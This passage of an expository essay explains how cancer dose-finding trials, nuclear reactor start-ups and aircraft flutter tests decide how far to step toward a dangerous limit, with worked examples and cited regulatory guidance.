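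The first three patients took 0.5 mg and none had a dose-limiting toxicity. For any value of *a*, the probability of that result is (1 − *p*)³, where *p* is the probability of toxicity at 0.5 mg. Bayes' theorem multiplies the initial weight of each value of *a* by this probability and rescales the weights to add up to one. Values of *a* below 0.5, which imply that the lowest dose would harm more than half of patients, fall from 39 percent of the weight to less than 2 percent. The mean of *a* rises from 1 to about 1.70, and putting this mean into the formula gives new estimates for all five doses.

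| Dose (mg/m² per day) | Initial guess | After 0 of 3 patients at 0.5 mg | After a further 1 of 3 at 3 mg | End of trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.1% | 7% | 6% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.3% | 14% | 12% |
| 3 | 15% | 0.6% | 20% | 17% |
| 5 | 33% | 3% | 39% | 36% |
| 6 | 50% | 11% | 55% | 53% |

The two middle columns follow from the model and the trial's results. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019) gives the final estimates and describes how the investigators responded. The rule was to give the next cohort the dose with an estimated risk closest to 33 percent. After the first cohort, this was 6 mg, twelve times the dose just tested. The investigators were uncomfortable with such a large step and gave 3 mg instead. One of the next three patients had a dose-limiting toxicity, and the model then recommended 5 mg.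 Four of the twelve patients who took that dose had a dose-limiting toxicity, and the investigators accepted it as the maximum tolerated dose.

The first recommendation rested on very little evidence, because the initial guesses already implied an 86 percent chance that all three patients would be unharmed at 0.5 mg. But the model has only one adjustable parameter, so results at the lowest dose shift the estimates for every dose. Wheeler and colleagues note that trials using one-parameter models tend to raise doses faster and put participants at higher risk than trials using two-parameter models, which describe the whole dose-toxicity curve better but may take longer to find the right dose.

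### Limits on the model's steps

The original method gave even the first patient the dose that researchers thought was closest to the target, which would have been 5 mg in the leukaemia trial. Many researchers considered this unsafe because the initial guesses might be wrong. Statisticians therefore proposed starting at a low dose based on animal studies, raising the dose by only one level at a time, and not raising it immediately after a dose-limiting toxicity. Trials often also limit the size of each increase, whatever the model recommends.

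If the leukaemia trial had banned skipping levels, its second cohort would have taken 1 mg. The investigators chose 3 mg, which was cautious but still skipped a level. A ban makes the steps depend again on a list of doses written in advance. The list matters because the model uses labels instead of milligrams. If the investigators guess the same risk for the next level, the model gives the same recommendation whether that level is 20 percent above the current dose or three times as high.

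Escalation with overdose control limits the risk more directly. Before each step, researchers calculate the probability that the proposed dose exceeds the maximum tolerated dose, and they do not escalate if it is above a set limit, such as 25 percent. In the leukaemia trial, after the first three patients, the model gives a probability of about 40 percent for 6 mg, just over 25 percent for 5 mg and 12 percent for 3 mg. With a 25 percent limit, the highest permitted dose would have been 3 mg, which the investigators chose by judgement. The safeguard still depends on the model and the initial guesses used to calculate the probability.

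A trial of the cancer drug rViscumin combined a fast start with model-guided dosing. The researchers gave one patient 10 ng/kg, the next 20, and so on up to 3,200 ng/kg for the tenth, mostly by doubling. None of the ten had even a moderate side effect. By then the planned steps were a constant 800 ng/kg, so the next one, to 4,000, was an increase of only 25 percent. The eleventh patient had a dose-limiting toxicity, and the researchers began to use the model to choose doses, without allowing it to skip levels. Wheeler and colleagues report that the trial ended after 37 patients with a maximum tolerated dose of 5,600 ng/kg, and that a 3+3 design would have treated at least 36 patients below that dose. The final estimate of the risk of a dose-limiting toxicity at 5,600 ng/kg was 16 percent, but it was imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6 to 44 percent.

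### Comparisons of real trials

Most of the evidence that these designs outperform 3+3 comes from simulations. Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues (2012) compared real trials in *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials*. They collected 84 first-in-human trials of targeted cancer drugs, which act on particular molecular pathways. All 84 had reached a maximum tolerated dose, and two fit none of the three main designs.

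| | 3+3 | Accelerated titration | Modified continual reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 41 | 35 | 6 |
| Mean ratio of maximum tolerated dose to starting dose | 9 | 22 | 30 |
| Range of that ratio | 1–100 | 1–216 | 12–83 |
| Median number of dose levels | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Mean patients below the maximum tolerated dose | 20 | 19 | 23 |
| Mean patients above it | 9 | 10 | 4 |

The newer designs covered a wider range of doses, about thirtyfold on average compared with ninefold, with about the same number of patients treated below the maximum tolerated dose. The advantage looks smaller when counted in doublings, about five compared with three. A few very wide ranges may also have raised the averages.

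The comparison cannot show that the designs caused the difference. The ratio depends on the drug and on how low the researchers started, neither of which results from the design. Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues suggest that researchers chose faster designs when animal studies had shown a wide gap between effective and toxic doses. If so, researchers would have had to raise the dose further in these trials under any design. The finding that fewer patients received more than the maximum tolerated dose under continual reassessment comes from only six trials. The review also could not show whether any trial had found the right dose, and only 20 of the 84 reports gave the trial's duration.

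Other retrospective comparisons have produced conflicting results on safety. Le Tourneau and colleagues describe one review that found 3+3 the safest design and no less effective than faster ones, and another that found more tumour responses and no extra toxicity when patients could move to higher doses. A fair test would randomly assign similar drugs, or at least similar patients, to different designs.

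### Which designs researchers use

The continual reassessment method has spread slowly. Wheeler and colleagues cite reviews in which model-based designs made up 1.6 percent of early cancer trials published from 1991 to 2006 and 5.4 percent of those from 2008 to 2014. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* (Li, Zhou and Yan, 2024) reviewed 256 trials from 2020 to 2022. Riviere and colleagues report that 73.9 percent of those trials used 3+3 and 6.4 percent used a model-based design. The reasons they give for the slow uptake include a lack of software, unfamiliarity among doctors and safety boards, and little proof of an advantage outside simulations.

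The Bayesian optimal interval design, or BOIN, is a simpler alternative that has done better. Researchers compare the observed rate of dose-limiting toxicity at the current dose with two limits that statisticians calculate before the trial. For a target of 30 percent, the usual limits are about 24 and 36 percent. The researchers raise the dose if the rate is below the lower limit, reduce it if the rate is above the upper one, and otherwise treat more patients at the same dose. If two of six patients have a dose-limiting toxicity, researchers using BOIN therefore stay at that dose, while those using 3+3 reduce it.

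Riviere and colleagues cite a review of company-sponsored protocols from 2021 to 2024 in which 40 percent used 3+3 and 32 percent used BOIN. These figures probably overstate the change since 2022, because companies may adopt new designs sooner than universities do. In 2021 the FDA formally accepted BOIN as suitable for finding a maximum tolerated dose, which may have encouraged its use. Free, easy-to-use software may also have encouraged it.

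### Side effects that come too late

Like the 3+3 rule, these designs usually count only dose-limiting toxicities from the first few weeks of treatment. Suppose 30 percent of patients at some dose eventually have one, but only a third of these toxicities occur within that period. Researchers would see a rate of 10 percent, and under the 3+3 rule they would move up from that dose about 91 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent if all the toxicities came early. Using a statistical model does not solve this problem. If the same proportion of toxicities came late at higher doses, a design that aimed for a rate of 30 percent within the observation period would settle on a dose that eventually causes dose-limiting toxicities in 90 percent of patients.

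In a few of the trials that Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues reviewed, researchers later had to lower the maximum tolerated dose because toxicities appeared after the observation period. *Determining drug dose in the era of targeted therapies* (2022) notes that patients take targeted drugs for longer than traditional chemotherapy and that side effects may emerge later in treatment.

Harm that builds up over several courses is also hard to detect. Simon and colleagues found substantial cumulative toxicity in only three of their 20 trials. But many patients leave early because their cancer progresses, so a trial may end with little information about later courses. Intrapatient escalation makes detection harder still, because a reaction in the third course could come from the latest, higher dose or from the total so far. The parameter α in Simon and colleagues' model can separate these two effects,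 but researchers rarely estimate it. None of the seven accelerated titration trials published in 2007 and 2008 reported fitting the model to find the recommended dose.

Waiting several months for late reactions at every dose could make a trial impractically slow. The time-to-event version of the continual reassessment method lets new patients join while earlier ones are still under observation. A patient who has completed a third of the observation period without harm counts as a third of an unharmed patient. This makes a dose look safer than it is if most of the harm comes near the end of the period. In simulations with late toxicity, the method was more efficient than 3+3. However, Le Tourneau and colleagues mention two real trials in which it put more patients on doses below the recommended one than 3+3 would have.

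BOIN has a similar extension. *Sitravatinib in combination with nivolumab plus ipilimumab* (2025), a trial in advanced kidney cancer, used it because the three-drug combination was expected to cause late side effects. The trial counted dose-limiting toxicities over nine weeks, but investigators could choose a dose for new patients before everyone at the previous dose had completed that period.

*BE-BOIN* (2026) compares four recent designs in simulated trials with late toxicity. On average, the designs identified the correct maximum tolerated dose in only 52 to 56 percent of trials. The design based on continual reassessment gave too high a dose to about four more patients per trial than the BE-BOIN design. When the highest available dose was the correct one, it chose that dose in 87 percent of trials, compared with 68 percent for BE-BOIN, because it tended to raise the dose more aggressively.

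## Where a reactor holds during start-up, and when its steps are smaller

Operators of a new reactor know their target power in advance, so they can plan a few large steps and use nearly the same ones at every plant. They need smaller steps when they first bring a reactor to criticality, because nobody knows exactly where that point is. They also need smaller steps when they raise an existing reactor above its original licensed power.

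### Tests below 5 percent

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out the usual American sequence in its 2013 guide, which it has since decided to revise. The guide is advisory, so a plant's owner may use other methods if it can justify them.

Operators begin below 5 percent of rated power, where a mistake releases little heat. They measure how strongly the control rods slow the chain reaction and how the reaction responds to temperature. They also compare the pattern of neutrons across the core with the prediction. A mismatch may mean that fuel is in the wrong place or a control rod has come loose from its drive.

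Once the reactor starts producing heat, staff can also test equipment that previously lacked enough steam, such as steam-driven pumps. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects the owner to evaluate and approve all the low-power results before raising the power further.

### The four main levels

The NRC recommends major tests at about 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of rated power. At all four levels, staff compare the core's power distribution with the design values, calibrate instruments, check the automatic controls, and make the plant follow changes in electrical load. They run other tests at only one or two levels.

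| Power | Examples of tests |
|---|---|
| 10–20% | Loss of the turbine generator and the outside electricity supply together |
| 25% | Opening and closing of relief valves and steam-line isolation valves |
| 50% | Full insertion of one powerful control rod, then its return |
| 75–85% | Control of xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons and can make power shift around the core (pressurized-water reactors) |
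| 50% and 90% | Loss of feedwater heating, which sends colder water to the reactor |
| 100% | Turbine shutdown, sudden loss of the whole electrical load, closure of all steam-line isolation valves at once |

Staff run each test at the lowest practical power unless it requires a specific level. The NRC also wants tests ordered so that safety never depends entirely on untested equipment. Staff therefore try the isolation valves at 25 percent power before closing them all together at full power. Where practical, each test should last long enough for temperatures and pressures to settle, because some faults appear only after equipment has run for a while.

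Boiling-water reactors need a slightly different plan because their operators change the power by adjusting the flow of water through the core as well as by moving control rods. The NRC therefore asks for holds at suitable combinations of power and flow.

A transformer fire in the switchyard interrupted start-up tests at Watts Bar Unit 2 on 30 August 2016, Power Magazine reports. The reactor's own systems responded as designed, but staff had to replace the transformer, and the new one entered service on 26 September. A hold can evidently last for weeks even when nothing is wrong with the reactor. In the final test, the plant suddenly lost half its electrical load while running at full power. It was back at full power on 30 September.

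### The checks before each step

At each hold, staff calculate the reactor's true thermal power from the flow and temperature of its water and steam. They then adjust the neutron detectors to match this calculation, called a heat balance. If the detectors read 10 percent too low, a reactor that operators believed was at 50 percent power would be at about 56 percent. Staff also look for leaks, unexpected radioactivity and excessive vibration.

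Just before raising power to the next level, plant staff reset the high-flux trip, which shuts the reactor down automatically if the neutron level rises too far. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission allows a setting up to 20 percent above that next power level, unless the plant's licence is stricter. If that means 20 percentage points of rated power, the trip for a climb from 50 to 75 percent can be set no higher than 95 percent.

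Staff then extrapolate two measurements of the fuel from the current power to the new trip setting. One is the heat produced per metre by the hottest part of a fuel rod. The other is the margin before a film of steam forms on a rod and stops water from cooling it properly. Suppose the hottest part of a rod produces 20 kilowatts per metre at 50 percent power. If heat rises in proportion to power, that part will produce 30 kilowatts per metre at 75 percent and 38 at the trip setting of 95 percent. Both heat figures should be within the fuel's limit before managers approve the step.

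This check is stricter than asking whether the next hold is safe, because it covers the highest power the reactor should reach if the operators overshoot and the automatic system has to intervene.

### Why fixed fractions are usually enough

Holds don't have to be at quarters of full power, and Watts Bar used 30 percent for its first main hold. Fixed fractions work because engineers have already analysed the plant at full power, including accidents that might begin there. The NRC does not want staff to run tests or configurations outside this analysis. Each hold therefore checks a prediction, and a large discrepancy is a reason to stop even if the measured value is still safe.

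The predictions have to be realistic for this to work. Engineers assume unfavourable conditions for accident analysis, but the NRC wants start-up predictions to use real or expected values and the plant's actual condition. A very pessimistic prediction would leave so much room for error that a faulty plant could appear to pass.

Operators can also reverse a step in power within seconds by inserting the control rods, although the fuel continues to give off some heat.

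Predictions have been wrong often enough to justify the holds. Bays, Jaradat and colleagues reviewed past start-ups of unusual reactor designs in *Startup Physics Testing of Advanced Reactors* (2024). At Japan's High Temperature Engineering Test Reactor, the plate supporting the core became much hotter than predicted as the power rose. After further analysis, engineers raised the temperature limit. They may well have been right, but a limit gives less protection if people can revise it after an unwelcome result. At Superphénix, a French reactor cooled by liquid sodium, the control rods had significantly less effect than their designers intended. Engineers adjusted their calculations to fit the measurements.

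The case for fixed fractions is weaker when a design relies on untried safety features, because the analysis is less certain. The NRC can ask for tests of the individual features or of a full prototype. It can also impose extra conditions on the prototype's location, safety equipment and operation.

### The approach to criticality

Bringing a reactor to criticality for the first time is more like a drug trial, because the operators have only an estimate of the critical point. Bays and colleagues report that engineers at the Japanese test reactor mispredicted the critical mass, the amount of fuel needed for criticality. The engineers later found that their computer models had not accurately described impurities in the fuel blocks and graphite.

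Researchers also assemble fuel in laboratories to find the critical point. The American Nuclear Society's *Conduct of Critical Experiments* (2000) notes that they often cannot set the exact controls beforehand, because the experiment is meant to supply the information they would need. It allows a higher chance of an accidental surge than would be acceptable in a power reactor, because critical assemblies contain few radioactive fission products and researchers operate them remotely from behind shielding.

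These researchers have a great advantage over doctors, because they can measure how close they are. Let *k* be the number of neutrons in one generation of the chain reaction divided by the number in the generation before. The reactor is critical when *k* is 1. Below that, the reaction would die out, so staff add a neutron source that supplies *S* new neutrons per generation. *Introduction to Kyoto University Critical Assembly (KUCA)*, a laboratory textbook, adds up the neutrons descended from every earlier generation:

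*S* + *Sk* + *Sk*² + *Sk*³ + … = *S* / (1 − *k*)

The chain reaction therefore multiplies the source by *M* = 1 / (1 − *k*). If *k* is 0.9, *M* is 10, and if *k* is 0.99, *M* is 100. Since *M* grows without limit as *k* approaches 1, operators plot its inverse, which falls to zero at criticality:

1 / *M* = 1 − *k*

Reactor operators rarely know the strength of the source, so they divide the count rate at the start by the current count rate, as the US Department of Energy's training handbook *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)* (1993) explains. This ratio begins at 1 and reaches zero at criticality. Operators can estimate where criticality will occur by drawing a line through the latest points and extending it to zero.

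### Going half the remaining distance

In an example from DOE's *Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), operators gradually withdraw a control rod. The values in the last column below come from extending a straight line through each reading and the one before it.

| Rod withdrawn (inches) | Counts per second | Starting rate ÷ current rate | Predicted critical position (inches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1.000 | – |
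| 2 | 55 | 0.909 | 22.0 |
| 4 | 67 | 0.746 | 13.2 |
| 6 | 86 | 0.581 | 13.1 |
| 8 | 120 | 0.417 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 192 | 0.260 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 500 | 0.100 | 13.2 |

The reactor becomes critical with the rod withdrawn about 13 inches, but a line through the first two readings puts criticality at 22 inches. That line is too flat because the first part of the rod's travel has little effect. If the operators trusted it and withdrew the rod to 20 inches, they would go about 7 inches past criticality.

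A common rule of thumb is to move no more than half the predicted remaining distance in one step. After the reading at 2 inches, the predicted remaining distance is 20 inches, so the operators may withdraw the rod another 10. They stop at 12 inches, just short of criticality, and the count rate jumps from 55 to 500. A line through the readings at 2 and 12 inches now predicts criticality at 13.2 inches. The next step is half the remaining 1.2 inches, which takes the rod to about 12.6 inches.

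The rule keeps the reactor below criticality as long as the predicted distance is less than twice the true distance. In this example the rule only just works, because the first prediction was 20 inches and the true distance was about 11. If operators moved a quarter of the predicted distance each time, they would stay below criticality even with predictions nearly four times the true distance, but they would need more steps.

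Random variation also makes early predictions imprecise. A five-minute measurement gives 15,000 counts at 50 counts per second, and the second reading, at 55 per second, gives 16,500. The difference of 1,500 has a random error of about 180, or 12 percent, even if the detectors work perfectly. Later readings are more precise because there are more neutrons to count.

Each time operators halve the true distance to criticality, the count rate roughly doubles. In another DOE example, it rises from 42 to 83 counts per second as *k* rises from 0.9901 to 0.9950. Seven such steps would leave less than 1 percent of the original distance and raise the count rate by a factor of about 128. These steps shrink because the measured distance has shrunk, unlike the steps in a modified Fibonacci series.

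Written procedures apply the same idea but don't always specify a half. *Introduction to Kyoto University Critical Assembly (KUCA)* has students decide the first few additions of fuel before the experiment and base the final ones on the latest prediction. For commercial reactors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommends a loading pattern in which each added fuel element generally has less effect than the ones before it.

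*Procedure for Critical Experiment* gives specific amounts in its instructions for a small research reactor in Raleigh, North Carolina. The staff expected criticality at 715 grams of uranium-235, give or take 50. They were to begin with 400 grams, slightly more than half the expected mass, then add 100 grams, about a third of the remainder, and calculate each later addition from the results so far. Within 5 percent of the critical mass, they were to switch to small increments totaling no more than 40 grams. The person adding the uranium solution had to be ready to withdraw the same amount immediately.

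### When the line misleads

The inverse count rate does not always fall in a straight line. The Kyoto textbook shows that the curve's shape depends on the detector's position, so the true critical mass may be above or below the prediction. If the curve falls steeply and then flattens, operators expect criticality too early, and the only consequence is extra steps. If it starts flat and then drops, they expect criticality too late and may take a step that is too large.

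Bays and colleagues report that at Fort St. Vrain, a gas-cooled reactor in Colorado, the curve flattened during fuel loading but later bent in the dangerous direction when operators withdrew control rods from the full core. Staff found that the detectors outside the core could give a false reading of the reactor's power when the inner and outer rods were at different positions. They then restricted how operators could move the rods.

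No fixed fraction protects against every error of this kind, so operators need other safeguards. During fuel loading, the NRC normally expects at least three working neutron monitors in a boiling-water reactor and two in a pressurized-water reactor. It also suggests stopping if the neutron counts rise unexpectedly. Every reactor that Bays and colleagues reviewed could stop an accidental chain reaction by moving neutron-absorbing parts or injecting an absorbing material.

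Operators must also limit how fast they take a step. The NRC recommends that a reactor not pass through criticality with a period shorter than about 30 seconds. The period is the time power takes to grow by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7, so this limit allows power to grow roughly sevenfold in a minute. *Criticality Accidents* describes a 1961 experiment at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in which two pieces of enriched uranium came together too quickly. The surge produced between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ fissions, which would release roughly 30 to 300 kilojoules. Nobody received a radiation dose, and the experiment resumed the next day.

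### The last addition

Operators who go half the remaining distance to criticality with each step never quite reach it, and fuel often comes in pieces they cannot divide. Eventually the smallest possible addition takes them past the critical point, so they have to calculate how far past it they will go.

Hutchinson, Cutler and colleagues (2014), in *K-eff vs Fraction of Critical Mass*, describe how Los Alamos National Laboratory does this in a training exercise. Students stack thin sheets of enriched uranium between plates of clear plastic. They estimate the critical number of sheets from the last two points of the plot and then predict *k* after the final addition:

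*k* = (number of sheets after the addition / estimated critical number)^0.30

Researchers measure any excess above criticality in dollars. Most neutrons emerge at the moment of fission, but a small fraction, called delayed neutrons, emerge later and slow the growth in power enough for people to control it. At one dollar, the chain reaction can sustain itself without the delayed neutrons, and power rises extremely fast. In this stack, one dollar corresponds to a *k* of about 1.008.

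In one exercise, the students estimated criticality at 21.6 sheets and planned to use 22. For 22 sheets, the formula gives a *k* of about 1.0055, or 0.7 dollars above criticality, but the measured excess was 0.30 dollars. Across five exercises, the measured excess ranged from 0.01 to 0.40 dollars, well below a full dollar.

Hutchinson and colleagues found that an exponent of 0.25 fits this stack better, because the plastic makes it behave more like a uranium solution than solid metal. Above criticality, the larger exponent overstates the excess, which errs on the safe side. Their advance calculation, a computer simulation, was about 7 percent too low even for this simple, familiar stack. It put the critical number at 20.21 sheets, while the real experiments averaged 21.7. They attribute the gap mainly to missing data on how the plastic scatters neutrons.

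### Raising the power of an existing reactor

Owners can apply for an uprate, which lets them run a reactor above its original licensed power. In the NRC's *Generic Guidelines for Extended Power Uprate Testing Programs*, the smallest type adds less than 2 percent and relies on more accurate measurements of reactor power. Extended uprates are much larger and can require changes to the plant.

In 2002, the energy company Exelon raised the power of Quad Cities Unit 2, a boiling-water reactor in Illinois, from 2,511 to 2,957 megawatts of heat. This 17.8 percent increase was smaller than any of the quarter-power steps in a normal start-up. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Exelon used an approved general method of analysis, and the Commission had already allowed power increases based on that method at three other plants.

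The extra power broke the steam dryer, a large metal structure above the core that removes water droplets from the steam. The first failure came about three months after the uprate. The NRC's *Additional Flow-Induced Vibration Failures After a Recent Power Uprate* (2004) describes this and two later failures, one of them at Unit 1.

| Failure | Warning signs | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 2, June 2002 | Wetter steam; small changes in pressure, water level and steam flow | A cover plate broke loose, and pieces entered a steam line |
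| Unit 2, May–June 2003 | Wetter steam only | Cracks about 90 inches long; broken or detached braces |
| Unit 1, October–November 2003 | Wetter steam; changes in steam flow and pressure | A piece about 6.5 by 9 inches was missing; a relief valve and pipe supports also suffered damage |

After the first failure, Exelon fitted thicker cover plates with stronger welds, but the next cracks appeared elsewhere on the dryer. According to the NRC (2003), staff noticed wetter steam on 6 May 2003, reduced the power later that month and began shutting down on 10 June. The NRC's *Summary of Telephone Conference with Exelon on Quad Cities Unit 2* (2004) records more cracks in March 2004, after about eight months at the higher power.

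At higher power, a reactor makes more steam, and the steam flows faster. A 17.8 percent increase in its speed raises its dynamic pressure by about 39 percent. The load can grow much more than that if the flow excites an acoustic resonance in the steam pipes, much as air blown across a bottle makes a note. A resonance may appear over a narrow range of speeds, so the effects of one power increase are not a reliable guide to those of the next.

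Plant owners and NRC staff paid too little attention to the dryer when preparing for uprates. The dryer performs no safety function, and the NRC acknowledged that both groups had examined such parts less closely. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2004), an advocacy group that called the uprate an experiment, quotes Exelon's explanation that there was "a lack of industry experience and knowledge" of dryer failures caused by flow-induced vibration. The NRC considered it very unlikely that loose parts would prevent a safe shutdown, but fragments had travelled through steam lines, and one missing piece had apparently passed through a pump.

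Smaller steps alone would probably not have prevented these failures. Exelon blamed metal fatigue, in which repeated vibration slowly produces cracks. A plate that vibrates 30 times a second goes through about 2.6 million cycles in a day and nearly 240 million in three months, so it could look sound after a one-day hold and still fail later. Staff therefore have to measure the vibration and compare it with the level the metal can withstand indefinitely.

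The Nuclear Regulatory Commission included this lesson in its 2013 guide for new reactors. At appropriate points in the rise to full power, plant staff check for acoustic resonance and monitor the vibration of pipes and internal parts, including the dryer in a boiling-water reactor. If the data suggest that a part might reach its structural limit, they must reduce the power, then recalculate the loads and show that the part is strong enough before raising the power again.

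Vermont Yankee, another boiling-water reactor, took smaller steps when it raised its power by 20 percent in 2006. Its licence required 24-hour holds at 105, 110 and 115 percent of the original power. During each hold, staff evaluated the dryer using strain gauges on the steam lines and sent the results to the NRC. If steam speed rose in proportion to power, each 5-point step would raise the steam's dynamic pressure by about 10 percent.

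## Clearing the next speed in flight tests

A flight-test team must show, with a safety margin, that flutter will not occur at any speed and altitude at which the aircraft is meant to fly, and it usually hopes never to reach the speed at which flutter begins. Engineers call this work envelope expansion, and it starts well inside the range that calculations show to be safe.

Kehoe traces the method to Von Schlippe, who in 1935 began shaking German aircraft in flight at higher and higher speeds and plotting how strongly they vibrated. Until then, pilots had flown to maximum speed to see whether the structure stayed stable. The response to shaking rises steeply near the flutter speed, much as a reactor's neutron count does near criticality, so testers can detect the approach of flutter before the aircraft reaches that speed. German teams used the method successfully until 1938, when a Junkers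 JU90 fluttered and crashed during tests, probably because the equipment shook the structure inadequately and the instruments recorded its response poorly.

### Mach number and dynamic pressure

A flight-test team increases two variables in steps: dynamic pressure and Mach number. Dynamic pressure sets the scale of the air loads. Mach number, the aircraft's speed divided by the speed of sound, affects how those loads are spread over the wings and tail. As an aircraft approaches Mach 1, shock waves form on its surfaces and move as the speed changes. The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024) warns that the wings and tails of airliners and other large aircraft are more likely to flutter at high dynamic pressure and at Mach numbers just below and around 1.

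If *p* is the air pressure at the aircraft's height and *M* is its Mach number, the dynamic pressure *q* is

*q* = 0.7 × *p* × *M*²

The same Mach number can therefore produce very different loads. These figures are for Mach 0.8 in a standard atmosphere:

| | At 10,000 feet | At 40,000 feet |
|---|---|---|
| Air pressure | 69.7 kPa | 18.8 kPa |
| True airspeed | 511 knots | 459 knots |
| Dynamic pressure | 31.2 kPa | 8.4 kPa |
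| Equivalent airspeed | 439 knots | 228 knots |

At the lower height, the aircraft flies only 11 percent faster, but the dynamic pressure is 3.7 times as high. Engineers often plan flutter tests using equivalent airspeed, which is the speed that would give the same dynamic pressure at sea level.

A team can use this difference to raise Mach number and dynamic pressure one at a time. It can first try Mach 0.8 at 40,000 feet, where the dynamic pressure is no higher than at Mach 0.42 at 10,000 feet, and then repeat the test at a lower altitude. *Evaluation of four subcritical response methods for on-line prediction flutter onset* describes a similar approach in wind-tunnel tests, where researchers held the Mach number constant and raised the dynamic pressure in steps, at five Mach numbers from 0.65 to 1.15. Kehoe reports that flight-test teams typically arrange their test points in increasing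 order of both Mach number and dynamic pressure.

### How flutter starts

In its advice to amateur aircraft builders, the FAA (2023) explains flutter using the example of a wing and its aileron, the hinged surface at the back of the wing that makes the aircraft roll. Suppose rising air bends the wing upwards. If the aileron's centre of mass is behind its hinge, the aileron lags behind the wing and swings downwards. This gives the wing more lift, which bends it further up. When the wing springs back, the aileron lags in the other direction and the air pushes the wing further down, so the air adds energy to the vibration in each cycle.

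At low speed, damping by the structure and the surrounding air removes energy from the vibration faster than the aileron's motion adds it, so the vibration dies away. As the speed rises, the air adds more energy per cycle, until at some speed it adds as much as the damping removes. Slightly above that speed, the vibration grows. The FAA warns that an increase of a quarter of a knot or less can remove the last of the damping.

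A wing can flutter even without an aileron, because it can both bend and twist. Each motion has its own natural frequency, and air loads change these frequencies as the aircraft speeds up. If the two frequencies come close together, the wing can twist at the point in each cycle where the extra lift reinforces the bending.

### What happens at a test point

*Flight Testing with the Flutterometer* (Lind, 2003) describes NASA's 2001 tests of a small wing designed to flutter. The wing was 18 inches long, weighed 2.66 pounds and hung beneath an F-15 fighter, which could fly safely at speeds that would make the wing flutter. Before the flights, engineers found that the wing's main bending vibration was at about 14 cycles per second and its main twisting vibration at about 22.

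The same sequence took place at each test point:

1. The pilot reached the planned speed and height, then flew straight and level for 30 seconds while instruments recorded the effects of turbulence.
2. Patches of material that move when electrified shook the wing. At one typical point, they swept from 5 to 35 hertz in 60 seconds.
3. Sensors sent the wing's response to a control room, where engineers estimated the damping of the bending and twisting vibrations.
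4. The control room looked for any trend towards instability and decided whether the pilot could go on to the next speed.

Engineers can measure damping by stopping the shaking and counting the cycles the vibration takes to fall to half its size. If it takes *n* cycles, the damping *g* is about 0.22 / *n*. A vibration that halves in 4 cycles has a damping of 0.055, and one that halves in 10 has 0.022. At the flutter speed, *g* is zero and the vibration never dies away.

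If the shaking continues at a constant force, engineers can use the size of the response instead, because it is roughly inversely proportional to the damping. The FAA's *Means of Compliance with Title 14 CFR, Part 23, § 23.629, Flutter* (2004), its guidance for small aircraft, says a team should normally stop and inspect the aircraft if the peak response has tripled gradually or doubled rapidly. Its example of a gradual increase is a rise from 10 to 30 units between 150 and 350 knots, and its example of a rapid one is a rise from 20 to 40 units between 250 and 280 knots.

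The rapid case calls for an earlier stop because a straight line through the implied damping would reach zero at 310 knots, only 30 knots above the last test. In the gradual case, the line would reach zero at 450 knots, 100 knots above the last test.

All these measurements depend on shaking the aircraft hard enough. Kehoe describes a 1950s test in which the pilot jabbed the rudder to excite the tail and nothing alarming happened. Small rockets then set off flutter at a speed 5 knots lower. In 1986, a Transavia PL12 passed flight tests that relied on turbulence and pulses from the controls, but its rudder and tail boom later shook violently in rough weather. Testers of the B-58 bomber found they had to shake it at least three to four times as hard as ordinary turbulence did. Poor elicitation in an AI assessment can similarly miss a capability that the model has.

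### How large the steps are

In its guidance for small aircraft, the FAA says the speed increments should depend on the speeds the aircraft has already flown, and it does not set them as a fixed number of knots. Up to the highest speed already flown, the team needs only enough test points to establish a trend. Beyond that speed, the FAA advises smaller increments and no more than two speeds at any one altitude per flight. A team may test more speeds if damping is very high or steadily increasing, or if engineers can analyse the data live. The FAA also calls for more increments between the design cruising speed and the design dive speed, which is the highest speed for which engineers design the aircraft.

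Suppose an aircraft with a design cruising speed of 200 knots and a design dive speed of 250 knots has flown to 160 knots. A team following this advice might test it at 180 and 200 knots, then every 10 knots up to 250. The step from 180 to 200 knots raises the dynamic pressure by 23 percent, while the step from 240 to 250 raises it by 8.5 percent. With a limit of two speeds per flight, the seven new speeds would take at least four flights at each height.

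Each 10-knot step adds more dynamic pressure than the one before. Going from 240 to 250 knots adds about 20 percent more than going from 200 to 210.

The FAA advises pilots of home-built aircraft to stay below 1.5 times the predicted stall speed when cruising on the first flight, and below 80 percent of maximum cruising speed during engine tests on the third, in both cases because of the risk of flutter. When pilots later check the airspeed indicator, they work up to cruising speed in increments of 10 knots or 10 miles per hour. The FAA recommends against planning high-speed runs within 10 percent of the red line, the speed that the pilot must never exceed.

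We can roughly estimate the step size for the NASA test wing from Lind's account. The team used 21 test points at Mach 0.50 to 0.85 and altitudes of 10,000 to 20,000 feet, starting near the lowest dynamic pressure at which the F-15 could operate effectively. If the slowest point was the highest and the fastest was the lowest, dynamic pressure rose from about 8 to 35 kPa. Twenty equal-ratio steps would then each raise dynamic pressure by about 8 percent, or speed by a little under 4 percent. If any points were repeated, the average step would be larger.

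For full-size aircraft, Kehoe counts the times that teams shook the structure to clear the flight envelope:

| Aircraft | Frequency sweeps | Tests at a single frequency |
|---|---|---|
| F-14 fighter | 489 | – |
| Gulfstream II ER business jet | 264 | – |
| Gulfstream III business jet | 177 | – |
| F-15 fighter | 132 | 156 |

These figures are larger than the number of speeds because a team may need several sweeps at one speed to excite different parts of the aircraft. The shaking is quick. At 15 seconds each, the F-14's sweeps would take about two hours. Most of the cost comes from the many flights needed to reach all the test points. Computers have made each point quicker to analyse, but Kehoe found that the total time had increased because teams analysed more data at each point and more sophisticated aircraft needed more points.

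### Extending the damping trend

Small steps are safer if the team can forecast what will happen at the next one. The most common forecasting method is to plot damping against speed and extend the line to zero damping.

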